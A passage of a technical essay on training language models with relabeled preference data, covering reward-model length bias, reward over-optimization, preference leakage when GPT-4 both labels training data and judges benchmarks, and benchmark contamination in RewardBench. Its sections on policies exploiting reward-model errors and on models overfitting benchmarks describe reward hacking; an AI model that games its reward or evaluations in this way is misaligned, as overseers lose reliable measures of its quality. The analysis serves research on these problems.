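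The results varied by task, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training on its own responses beat training on UltraFeedback's by 5.7 points on math prompts and 7.0 on coding prompts, but did worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Each category covers only part of the 805 prompts, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, relabeling helps most where correctness largely determines the label and the teacher's taste matters least.

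It is unclear why on-policy responses helped Llama 3 so much in one experiment and barely helped Llama 3.1 in the other. The two teams used different judges and sampling settings, and slightly different starting models.

Policies trained with the same judge and the same recipe can change by very different amounts. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from several open chat models and had ArmoRM pick the best and worst. With ordinary DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 28.2 to 46.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while Mistral 7B Instruct rose only from 21.3 to 22.5. Since ArmoRM judged both models' responses, the difference must come from the policies and their responses, or from how well the training settings suited each model.

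### Scores for text that nobody has judged

A reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. If a response resembles those that GPT-4 or people judged, their labels largely determine its score. Otherwise the score depends on how the network happens to generalize. The relabeling loop takes a best and a worst response from nearly every batch, so preferences based on poorly supported scores enter the training data with the same weight as well-supported ones.

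Such a label may not match the teacher's preference, since GPT-4 never judged text of that kind and might have chosen the other response. When it doesn't match, the policy learns the reward model's own errors. Dong and colleagues suspect that this happened when they used UltraRM-13B, which is weak at reasoning, as the reward model. They suggest it may have favored code with many comments, which look helpful but add nothing useful.

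Policies move a long way from where they started. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which the trained policy's responses were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as probable under that policy as under the initial model. Over a 300-token response, that is only about 9% per token. The text may still look ordinary, but it can differ from the judged responses in ways that affect its score. In Dong and colleagues' own experiment, five of the six prompt sources had also supplied training data for the reward model, so it was mainly the responses that were new.

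Reward over-optimization occurs when training raises the reward model's score after the actual quality of the responses has stopped improving or begun to fall. Selecting the highest-scoring response contributes to this, because the reward model may have overestimated that response's quality.

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed. Within a batch of 16 responses, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.5. The top-scoring response then scores about 1.97 points above the batch average, with 1.58 from quality and 0.39 from error. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt may become more alike. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.3 while the error stays the same, the top response scores 1.03 points above average, with only 0.27 from quality. Error then makes up almost three-quarters of the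 margin, although the reward model hasn't changed.

This gives developers a reason to stop after a few rounds or collect new labels. It also makes the reward model's average score a poor measure of progress, since that score would rise in both situations.

### How a small bias grows

Relabeling can also make a preference much stronger than it was in the teacher. The best policy for a given reward model multiplies the initial policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\eta}$ and rescales. The parameter $\eta$, called $\beta$ in the earlier formulas, is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Dong and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1.

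Suppose the initial policy gives a longer and a shorter answer to a question equally often. The two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.3 points higher. The odds of the longer answer then rise by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^3$, or about 20, and the policy's 50/50 split becomes about 95/5.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.3 points means the judge prefers the longer answer only 57% of the time, or at odds of $e^{0.3}$, about 1.35 to 1. Dividing the gap by $\eta = 0.1$ raises these odds to the tenth power. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps.

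| Bonus for the longer answer | How often the judge prefers it | How often the best policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99% |

Real differences in quality grow in the same way, which is why the method works. But a point of reward from bias counts as much as a point from quality. If the shorter answer deserves 0.2 more points but the longer one gets a 0.3 bonus for length, the longer answer scores 0.1 higher, and the policy gives the worse answer 73% of the time.

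A policy won't match this calculation exactly, because it trains on a limited number of pairs and may stop well short of the optimum. Picking the best and worst responses can also make the problem worse. The formula assumes random labels, with the longer answer winning 57% of the time, but in the actual loop the higher score always wins. Between two equally good answers, a bonus of 0.01 therefore produces the same label as a bonus of 0.3. If the longer answer wins every such pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy's preference for length grows, and only the short training run and low learning rate limit that growth.

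### Results for RLHF Workflow

In the 2024 experiments by Dong and colleagues, relabeling raised benchmark scores and also lengthened the policy's answers. They first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate example answers, then compared several ways of training it further. The table includes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts on which a GPT-4 model also judges the answers, and GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. The length column gives the average length of the Arena-Hard answers, where reported.

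| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.2 | 5.6 | – | 74.2 |
| One-off DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | – | 79.8 |
| Relabeling, three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 |
| Relabeling with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 |
| Relabeling by UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 |

Relabeling beat one-off DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. This is weaker evidence than the PairRM comparison that on-policy responses help, because one-off DPO used a dataset collected beforehand. If a different judge labeled that dataset, the two policies differed in the judge as well as in the source of the responses.

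The choice of reward model mattered as much as the loop itself. When UltraRM-13B labeled the data, the policy scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than it did with one-off DPO. UltraRM-13B also had a stronger length bias than the other reward model, and the policy trained on its labels wrote the longest answers. Dong and colleagues noticed that the training loss was lower with UltraRM-13B, and suggest that its labels may have been more consistent and easier to learn. Labels that follow a simple rule such as "prefer the longer answer" would also be consistent and easy to learn, so a low loss does not show that the labels are good.

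The length penalty shows how much a small bias can matter. The paper's own reward model gave scores with an average correlation of only 0.06 with length, yet subtracting 0.001 points per character cut the average answer length by 42%. The penalty for 300 extra characters equals the 0.3-point bonus in the earlier example, which at $\eta = 0.1$ is enough to cancel a 20-fold change in the odds. Part of the effect may come from the penalty overcorrecting and removing useful text.

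The benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether the shorter answers were better. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 6.8 points, while the Arena-Hard score, which has no length adjustment, fell by 7.0. The penalty slightly raised scores on two coding tests and slightly lowered the GSM8K score. GPT-4 models judge both chat benchmarks, so neither score is an independent check on whether the policy has learned GPT-4's preferences.

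Dong and colleagues also report that they could reach 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but with significantly lower scores on academic benchmarks. They chose which finished policy to release by having people look at answers to randomly selected prompts, so human judgment entered the process at the end.

### Replacing the reward model in SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen used the same kind of relabeling but changed the reward model. In their first version of *SimPO*, they sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and had PairRM choose the best and worst. They later had ArmoRM rank the responses instead, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of the model trained with SimPO rose from 44.7 to 53.7.

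ArmoRM's labels may not account for all of those nine points, because two training settings also changed. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a margin $\gamma$. The researchers raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3. This lowered the required gap in average log-probability, $\gamma/\beta$, from 0.56 to 0.30, and made the loss more sensitive to pairs that missed it.

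Results for other training methods suggest that the labels account for much of the gain. All eight of the other methods the researchers ran scored higher with ArmoRM's labels, by 1.0 to 11.2 points. DPO, which uses neither SimPO's margin nor its per-token score, rose from 40.3 to 48.2. The policy evidently learns something specific to the reward model, as step 5 of the argument requires, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of it came from GPT-4.

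After the switch to ArmoRM's labels, answers on AlpacaEval 2 became longer with DPO and slightly shorter with SimPO, which divides by length when it scores a response. Both methods used the same labels, so the training method helped determine how much of any length bias in them reached the policy.

Some changes in a policy don't reflect anyone's preferences. The released SimPO version of Llama 3 8B dropped from 78.5 to 57.4 on a version of GSM8K, a math test, and from 61.7 to 54.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. ArmoRM is good at recognizing correct math, so it is unlikely to have taught the policy to get sums wrong. Halving the learning rate almost eliminated the drops, with scores of 77.0 and 62.3, but the model then scored only 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers attribute the GSM8K and MMLU drops to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities.

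The team's policy built from Google's Gemma 2 9B didn't have this problem. Training it with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4 and left its GSM8K score at about 88. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, it moved from 36th place to 25th as of September 2024, so relabeling with ArmoRM taught the policy at least some things that people also like. But voters, too, can favor long or heavily formatted answers, so a better rank doesn't rule out inherited biases.

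### Asking an AI judge during training

Developers could instead skip the reward model and have a large language model judge the policy's new responses during training. Li and Khashabi describe a version of on-policy DPO in which a stronger language model labels pairs of the policy's responses.

Relabeling with GPT-4 as the judge removes one kind of error and makes the policy more dependent on GPT-4. Like a reward model, GPT-4 is a frozen function if the developers use one fixed version of it. But GPT-4 judges each response the policy writes, so the policy no longer learns from a reward model's guess about what GPT-4 would prefer. The conclusion that the policy learns only GPT-4's preferences would therefore fit this method much better than it fits relabeling with ArmoRM, which also learned from people.

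Using GPT-4 directly also loses the averaging that a reward model gets from training on many judgments. In the earlier example, where GPT-4 picks the better answer 75% of the time, a quarter of the policy's labels would be wrong, and the policy would have to average out the errors itself. Neither method removes systematic errors. A GPT-4 judge that favors formatted answers would favor them in every round, and training could amplify that preference just as it would a reward model's.

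Cost is less of an obstacle than with human judges. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per judgment, having a model such as GPT-4o rate every response in the three-round recipe from Dong and colleagues would cost under $9,600. Finding the best and worst responses by pairwise comparison would cost under $13,000. A reward model avoids that expense, and the project can rerun it later with the same weights.

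Developers could also combine the two methods, using the reward model for most responses and sending GPT-4 or people only the ones the reward model is least likely to score accurately, such as those least like its training data. Labels from people would add information about human preferences that a frozen reward model can't supply. Labels from GPT-4 would correct the reward model's mistakes in predicting GPT-4's preferences.

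## GPT-4 as both the source of labels and the judge of results

In many open projects, GPT-4 labels the data used to train a reward model, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores. The developers test the policy on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench (a set of short conversations graded out of ten), and on all three a GPT-4 model also judges the answers.

In *RLHF Workflow*, GPT models judged about two-thirds of the preference pairs used to train the project's reward model, and GPT-4 models judged all three of the chat benchmarks that Dong and colleagues report.

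### What an independent judge would add

An evaluation is independent of the training labels if the judge's errors are unrelated to the errors in those labels, where an error is any difference from what people would prefer. An independent judge can still be inaccurate, but its mistakes won't systematically favor the mistakes that the policy learned.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a response's appeal is the sum of its features, such as accuracy and bold text. People give feature $k$ the weight $h_k$, and the teacher gives it $h_k + d_k$, where $d_k$ is the teacher's bias. Suppose also that training increases each feature in proportion to the teacher's weight for it. If the teacher then judges the result, the gain it measures exceeds the gain people would see by

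$$\sum_k d_k (h_k + d_k) = \sum_k d_k h_k + \sum_k d_k^2$$

If another judge with biases $d'_k$ measures the same policy, the excess is

$$\sum_k d'_k h_k + \sum_k d'_k d_k$$

The last sum is zero on average when the teacher's and the judge's biases are unrelated, but when the judge is the teacher, it becomes a sum of squares, which can't be negative. If people care only about accuracy and the teacher also gives bold text a weight of 0.5, training raises accuracy by 1 and bold text by 0.5. People see a gain of 1, while the teacher measures 1.25 because it also counts the added bold text.

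A higher AlpacaEval 2 score after training on GPT-4-labeled preferences is good evidence that the policy moved toward what the GPT-4 judge prefers. It is weaker evidence that people would prefer the new policy, because some of the gain may come from biases that the labels and the judge share. Comparing two policies trained on the same labels doesn't remove the problem, because the policy that learned the labels more thoroughly gains more from the shared biases as well as from any real improvement.

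The GPT-4 version that judges the final results is usually later than the one that rated UltraFeedback in 2023, so the two judges are related but not identical. Measuring how much this relationship inflates scores would require experiments.

### How much a related judge changes the score

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured the effect by training pairs of student models and swapping the judge. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B to imitate GPT-4o's answers and another to imitate Gemini's, then had each teacher compare the two students on AlpacaEval 2's prompts. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini did.

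Their leakage score expresses this swing relative to the win rates:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA} - w_{AB}}{w_{AA} + w_{AB}} + \frac{w_{BB} - w_{BA}}{w_{BB} + w_{BA}}\right)$$

Here $w_{AB}$ is the win rate of model A's student when model B judges. The example gives 18.4%. If the two students are about evenly matched, the score is roughly how many percentage points the win rate changes when the judge changes.

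The researchers repeated the test with judges less closely related to the training data. In the last row of the table, the models used as judges had written no training answers and had only labeled pairs for DPO.

| Link between judge and training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| The judge's student wrote the answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
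| The judge's student wrote the answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote the answers | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A distant relative of the judge wrote the answers | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| The judge labeled pairs for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo judging data from GPT-4o counts as a close relative, and GPT-3.5 Turbo as a distant one.

The DPO row is the closest to training on UltraFeedback. The researchers first trained the student on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two of UltraFeedback's responses to each prompt. This produced less than a quarter of the leakage that imitation did. If the students were evenly matched, that leakage corresponds to a swing of about three points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with the 8.8 points that relabeling gained over one-off DPO in *RLHF Workflow*. However, the test covers only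 one small student and one pair of judges, and it did not include rounds of relabeling, which can amplify a bias.

The policy in *RLHF Workflow* also learned from answers written by GPT models before it trained on any preference pairs, and leakage was largest in imitation training. That would raise the policy's scores both before and after relabeling, so it matters more for comparisons with other teams' models than for the gain from relabeling.

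The leakage score only detects differences between judges, so a score near zero could mean that they are fair or that they share the same bias. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions, Gemini appeared the most biased toward its own student, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

Style explains a good part of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges didn't seem to recognize their students' answers. GPT-4o identified its student's answer in 52% of pairs, about chance, while a small classifier could tell which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. Warning the judge to be impartial didn't help. Adjusting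 the verdicts using a held-out set of examples was the most effective remedy they tried, and it reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

A judge and a policy can share mistakes as well as style. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favor models that make the same mistakes they do. Nine open models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. The judges had to decide whether each answer was correct without an answer key.

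The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Their measure starts from

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. In the earlier example of two judges who are each right 90% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

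Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

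No GPT model was among the judges, and the result is a correlation, so it gives no estimate for AlpacaEval 2. It does suggest that a judge isn't necessarily independent just because it is a different model from the teacher. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so replacing GPT-4 with another company's leading model may remove less of the shared error than expected.

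### The same policy under another GPT-4 setting

Dong and colleagues' relabeled policy scored 31.3 on AlpacaEval 2, but 37.2 with a different configuration of the GPT-4 judge that they say agrees better with people. The score could rise by 5.9 points without any change in the policy's answers. They give the second figure only for the final policy, so it's unclear whether its lead over one-off DPO would be larger or smaller under that configuration. They warned that small models can overfit benchmarks, whose test sets are finite and may not represent real use.

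The academic tests, which cover math, general knowledge, coding, science questions and common misconceptions, provide a check without a GPT-4 judge. On six of them, the relabeled policy's scores ranged from 1.4 points below to 1.2 points above those of the policy trained with one-off DPO. The relabeled policy was clearly ahead on the GPT-4-judged benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where it scored 8.46 against 8.17.

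The difference doesn't prove that the chat gains came from shared biases. Relabeling could have made the answers clearer or more complete without making the policy better at math, and Dong and colleagues attribute the chat gains to better style. But the academic tests don't measure whether people would like the new style, and the chat benchmarks aren't an independent check.

### Where RewardBench's labels come from

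Benchmarks for reward models also need a judge to decide which response should score higher. The best-known benchmark, the Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench* (2024), has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of RewardBench's pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and that people checked the labels by hand. GPT-4 is the usual judge on both, so its verdicts probably helped choose some of these pairs. Other pairs compare a correct program with a buggy one, a refusal with a harmful answer, or a good answer with a polished one that misses the question. The coding pairs depend least on any judge's preferences, and they belong to the category that accounts for about half of ArmoRM's lead over GPT-4 Turbo.

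Besides who judged the pairs, another concern is that some of Skywork's training prompts overlapped with RewardBench's. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap with a script from the benchmark's maintainers that looks for shared runs of seven or more words.

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 700K mixture | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
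| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Over a fifth of RewardBench's prompts had a match in Skywork's first dataset. Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, which Llama 3.1 405B generated. The maintainers suspect that Llama had been trained on these prompts and reproduced them. The 700K mixture used to train ArmoRM's backbone overlaps with RewardBench even more, so the problem isn't specific to Skywork.

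A matching prompt is less serious than a matching answer. For the Magpie pairs, Llama wrote new responses and ArmoRM labeled them, so a reward model that memorized a pair wouldn't have learned which of RewardBench's responses was better. It might still have an advantage on familiar subjects.

When Liu and colleagues retrained without the overlapping Magpie Ultra pairs, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had inflated the scores, one would expect them to fall. However, the 8B model lost 1.1 points in Chat, and the 27B model lost 1.5 in Chat-Hard. The researchers suggest that the removed pairs may have reflected preferences that differ from RewardBench's, but they did not examine the pairs closely enough to confirm this.

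The unreleased reward models that the team thought might be overfitted scored 95.5 and 96.8 after further filtering and the addition of 20,000 pairs. Developers can overfit a benchmark without training on any of its prompts if they repeatedly choose the training data that produces the best scores on it.

### Labels from votes, tests and answer keys

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to avoid AI judges. One part contains 16,038 comparisons that 6,120 people made on Chatbot Arena, covering 20 models and more than 121 languages. The other part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following. One of four models answered each prompt 32 times, and the researchers checked every answer with an answer key or a program.

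The second part resembles relabeling, because the reward model must rank several attempts by the same model. For the accuracy score, the researchers drew pairs with one correct and one incorrect attempt, so guessing would score 50%. The human votes are independent of GPT-4's labels, though voters have their own biases.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tried to make a harder successor to the original. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. How the researchers established the correct response depends on the category:

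| Category | Prompts | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Incorrect responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree, with spot checks |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked every example |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among answers, and people checked every example |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program tested whether the response followed the instruction |
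| Ties | 102 | People wrote or checked several equally good answers |

RewardBench 2 reduces the dependence on GPT-4 but doesn't eliminate it, because AI judges, including GPT-4o, helped label about half of its prompts.

The table below compares the reward models on all three benchmarks. The RewardBench column averages its four categories. ArmoRM's RewardBench 2 score comes from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison mentioned earlier, so it may not be exactly comparable with the two scores below it.

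| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE correctness | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 61 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 92.5 | 61 | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 93.8 | 56 | 75.8 |

All three look much weaker when the correct answer comes from an answer key or a program. On PPE correctness they are only 6 to 11 points above guessing, although a rule based on verbosity alone did worse, at 46%. The 27B model is first on RewardBench and last on PPE correctness. On RewardBench 2, it found the right response 40.3% of the time for precise instructions, compared with 94.2% for safety.

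An AI judge's score on these tests also depends on its prompt. GPT-4o mini scored 63% on PPE correctness with Arena-Hard's judging prompt and 56% with AlpacaEval's. The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice between GPT-4o mini and ArmoRM.

On RewardBench 2, Skywork's 27B model scored 75.3 when trained on data without the overlapping prompts and 75.8 when trained on the original data. Removing the prompts had raised its score by half a point on the first RewardBench, so both differences are probably noise.

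Malik and colleagues also trained new reward models on two datasets labeled by different judges. GPT-4o judged all 270,000 pairs in one, while ArmoRM labeled most of the 80,000 pairs in the other, from Skywork. For each of five small base models, training on the GPT-4o-labeled data gave factuality scores 8.5 to 12.9 points higher. AI judges also supplied the labels for the factuality test, so part of that lead may come from mistakes they share with GPT-4o. But Skywork's data gave better results on safety, where GPT-4o had applied the rubrics, so a shared judge can't be the whole explanation. The two datasets also differ in size and subject matter.

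A reward model's benchmark score is useful mainly if it predicts how well the reward model works in practice. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. But when they trained policies with PPO, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some with high scores produced poor ones because they came from a different model lineage than the policy. Both ArmoRM and the smaller Skywork-Reward model are built from Llama Instruct models, so their scores may be of little use in predicting how well they would train a policy from another lineage.

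### Fitting the benchmark

Other evidence also suggests that high scores on the original RewardBench have become less informative. Frick and colleagues trained policies with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare them. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that did worse in the users' votes. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less correlated for other teams' reward models than for their own, and suggested that developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

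Zhilin Wang (2025) argues more broadly in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that any benchmark with public prompts and answers is easy to game. Wang, who led the HelpSteer2-Preference work, became suspicious when a Skywork-Reward-V2 model far outscored earlier reward models on nearly every benchmark. Its developers had trained it on 40 million pairs but had not released the data, so nobody could check for overlap with the benchmarks.

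Wang tested the models on JudgeBench instead. In 154 of its questions, the prompt tells the model to repeat its answer letter five times, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. He removed this instruction and the repeated letters, then measured accuracy again.

| Skywork reward model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
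| V2 Llama 8B, fewer pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First Llama 8B, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First Llama 8B, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The model trained on 40 million pairs got 21 fewer questions right, while the others got 7 to 9 fewer. This suggests that it had learned something specific to JudgeBench's format, although Wang does not claim that the team trained on the benchmark. The first Skywork-Reward models show no unusual drop with either the original or the cleaned data.

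Wang also points out that scores on the benchmarks are barely correlated, which makes a model that leads all of them harder to explain. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison, scores on PPE's human votes and on RewardBench 2 correlate at 0.03. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the same two benchmarks across 17 reward models they trained themselves. Tuning by other teams could explain the difference, but so could a wider range of quality among the 17.

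Researchers still use both versions of RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of RewardBench 2's prompts to develop its judges' instructions and tests on the remaining 1,263, excluding ties. This split keeps the development and test prompts separate, but it can't undo any exposure the judges had before the project began.

Wang proposes benchmarks with private data, and perhaps a standard test in which researchers train the same policy with each reward model and compare the results. He expects such a test to be expensive. The finished policies would also need a judge, and if that judge were GPT-4, reward models trained on GPT-4's labels would again have an advantage.

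## What "open" discloses, and what replacing GPT-4's labels involves

For a reward model, "open" can mean three things. With open weights, anyone can download and run the model. With open data, anyone can read the preference pairs it trained on and look up who labeled them. With an open judge, anyone can run the model that produced the labels, check them, and label new responses the same way. ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward have open weights and open data, but GPT-4 supplied some of their labels, and only OpenAI can run GPT-4.

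| Reward model or dataset | Weights | Preference pairs | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Open | Open | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (closed); people |
| Skywork-Reward | Open | Open | Mostly ArmoRM (open); GPT-4 (closed); people |
| HelpSteer2 | – | Open | People |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Open | Not released as of 2025 | People and a group of open and closed models |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | Open | Open | Qwen3-235B (open) |

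Skywork-Reward is partly reproducible. ArmoRM's weights are public, so anyone can score the two responses in a Magpie pair and confirm the label, but this isn't possible for the GPT-4 ratings that ArmoRM learned from. Human labels aren't reproducible in this way either, although a new team can hire other annotators and give them the same instructions.

### How later users lose track of the judge

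The ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward teams listed their data sources, so GPT-4's role in both models is documented. It becomes hard to see only because later users describe the models briefly, without naming the sources.

*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses ArmoRM to help remove private details from text before a user sends it to a cloud service. Llama 3.1 8B proposes rewrites that delete or obscure a detail, and ArmoRM's scores guide a search through them. The appendix describes ArmoRM as learning its reward functions "from human feedback", although models judged about two-thirds of the preference pairs used to train its backbone.

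Huang and colleagues compare their system with GPT-4 and have GPT-4o rate how natural the rewrites sound. A reader who believes that ArmoRM learned only from people would take GPT-4o for an independent judge of text that ArmoRM helped select. This is less of a problem for their main privacy score, where their system gets 93.0 and GPT-4 gets 82.2, because that score comes from RoBERTa, an older model trained to recognize whether one sentence implies another.

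Li and Khashabi compared a policy's own responses with UltraFeedback's, using the 27B Skywork-Reward model "as a proxy of human judgment". They call it "the oracle reward model", meaning that the experiment treats its labels as correct, and chose it because it led RewardBench in November 2024. But people labeled fewer than one in five of its training pairs. The comparison is sound, since the same model labeled both kinds of response. Using a model in place of human judges matters more for their conclusions about creative writing and personal recommendations, where people's tastes differ and a reward model's labels depend most on who trained it.

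In Skywork's own paper on its second generation of reward models, Liu and colleagues describe the first generation's data as mainly "unfiltered human preferences and automatically curated synthetic data". That description omits ArmoRM, which labeled most of the pairs.

Tracing a dataset back to GPT-4 can take many steps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a model built on Skywork-Reward-V2 to help decide which responses to label. Liu and colleagues started the V2 data from the first Skywork-Reward dataset, which depends on UltraFeedback through ArmoRM. Readers would need to go through four earlier papers to find this out. Developers could shorten the search by publishing the share of labels from each judge with every release, including the judges behind any reward model they used.

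### What a closed judge costs

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, and it retires older versions from its API on announced dates. Retiring the version that rated UltraFeedback doesn't affect the stored ratings, so researchers can still train on them and compare them with another judge's labels.

They can no longer get new ratings from the same judge, so they can't have it rate a policy's latest responses, repeat a rating with the responses in a different order, or test whether it overrates answers in its own style. A later GPT model could do these jobs, but its preferences would be different.

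Relying on GPT-4's ratings also creates a licensing problem. UltraFeedback carries the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the data, but a license can pass on only the rights that the publisher holds. In 2023, when Cui and colleagues collected the ratings, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using GPT-4's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

It is unclear how this affects people who only download the ratings. The terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, so they may not bind someone who has never used GPT-4. A reward model also writes no text, so it may not compete with OpenAI, though a chat model trained on its scores might. The connection to OpenAI is weaker still for Skywork-Reward's Magpie pairs, because Llama models wrote the responses and ArmoRM labeled them. Open projects have used UltraFeedback since 2023 despite these questions,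 but a cautious company may prefer data that doesn't raise them.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used only public datasets whose licenses allow redistribution, and they recorded each dataset's license and source. This addresses the dataset publishers' conditions, but not whether a publisher who made the labels with a commercial model was free to release them under that license.

### Paying people instead

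NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the best-known open alternative with human judges. ArmoRM was trained on the first HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 has roughly 7,000 to 10,000 pairs, depending on the filtering, and HelpSteer3 (2025) has more than 40,000.

Human labels are expensive even for a dataset this size. The HelpSteer2-Preference project kept about 6,800 training pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, for a total of 20,000 to 34,000 judgments. At Lambert's lower estimate of a dollar per label, these would cost $20,000 to $34,000, not counting pairs the team paid for and discarded. AI ratings for all 256,000 UltraFeedback responses, at less than a cent each, would cost under $2,600, although GPT-4 was more expensive in 2023.

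To compare such datasets, Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them combined. They trained every model the same way and tested it on seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, with separate columns for PPE Preference, which uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, and RMB, which uses GPT-4 ratings that people then checked.

| Training data | Judge | PPE Preference | RMB | Average of seven |
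|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets combined | Mixed | 65.5 | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 68.8 |
| 700K mixture | GPT models and people | 63.6 | 69.1 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | ArmoRM | 61.7 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 61.5 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (100,000) | People | 69.4 | 57.3 | 61.7 |

UltraFeedback did as well as the much larger 700K mixture and slightly better than HelpSteer3. Part of its lead over HelpSteer3 comes from RMB, where a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings has an advantage. Without RMB, its average lead shrinks from about 0.5 points to 0.3, which is too small to matter. HelpSteer2 did considerably worse, but it is far smaller than UltraFeedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

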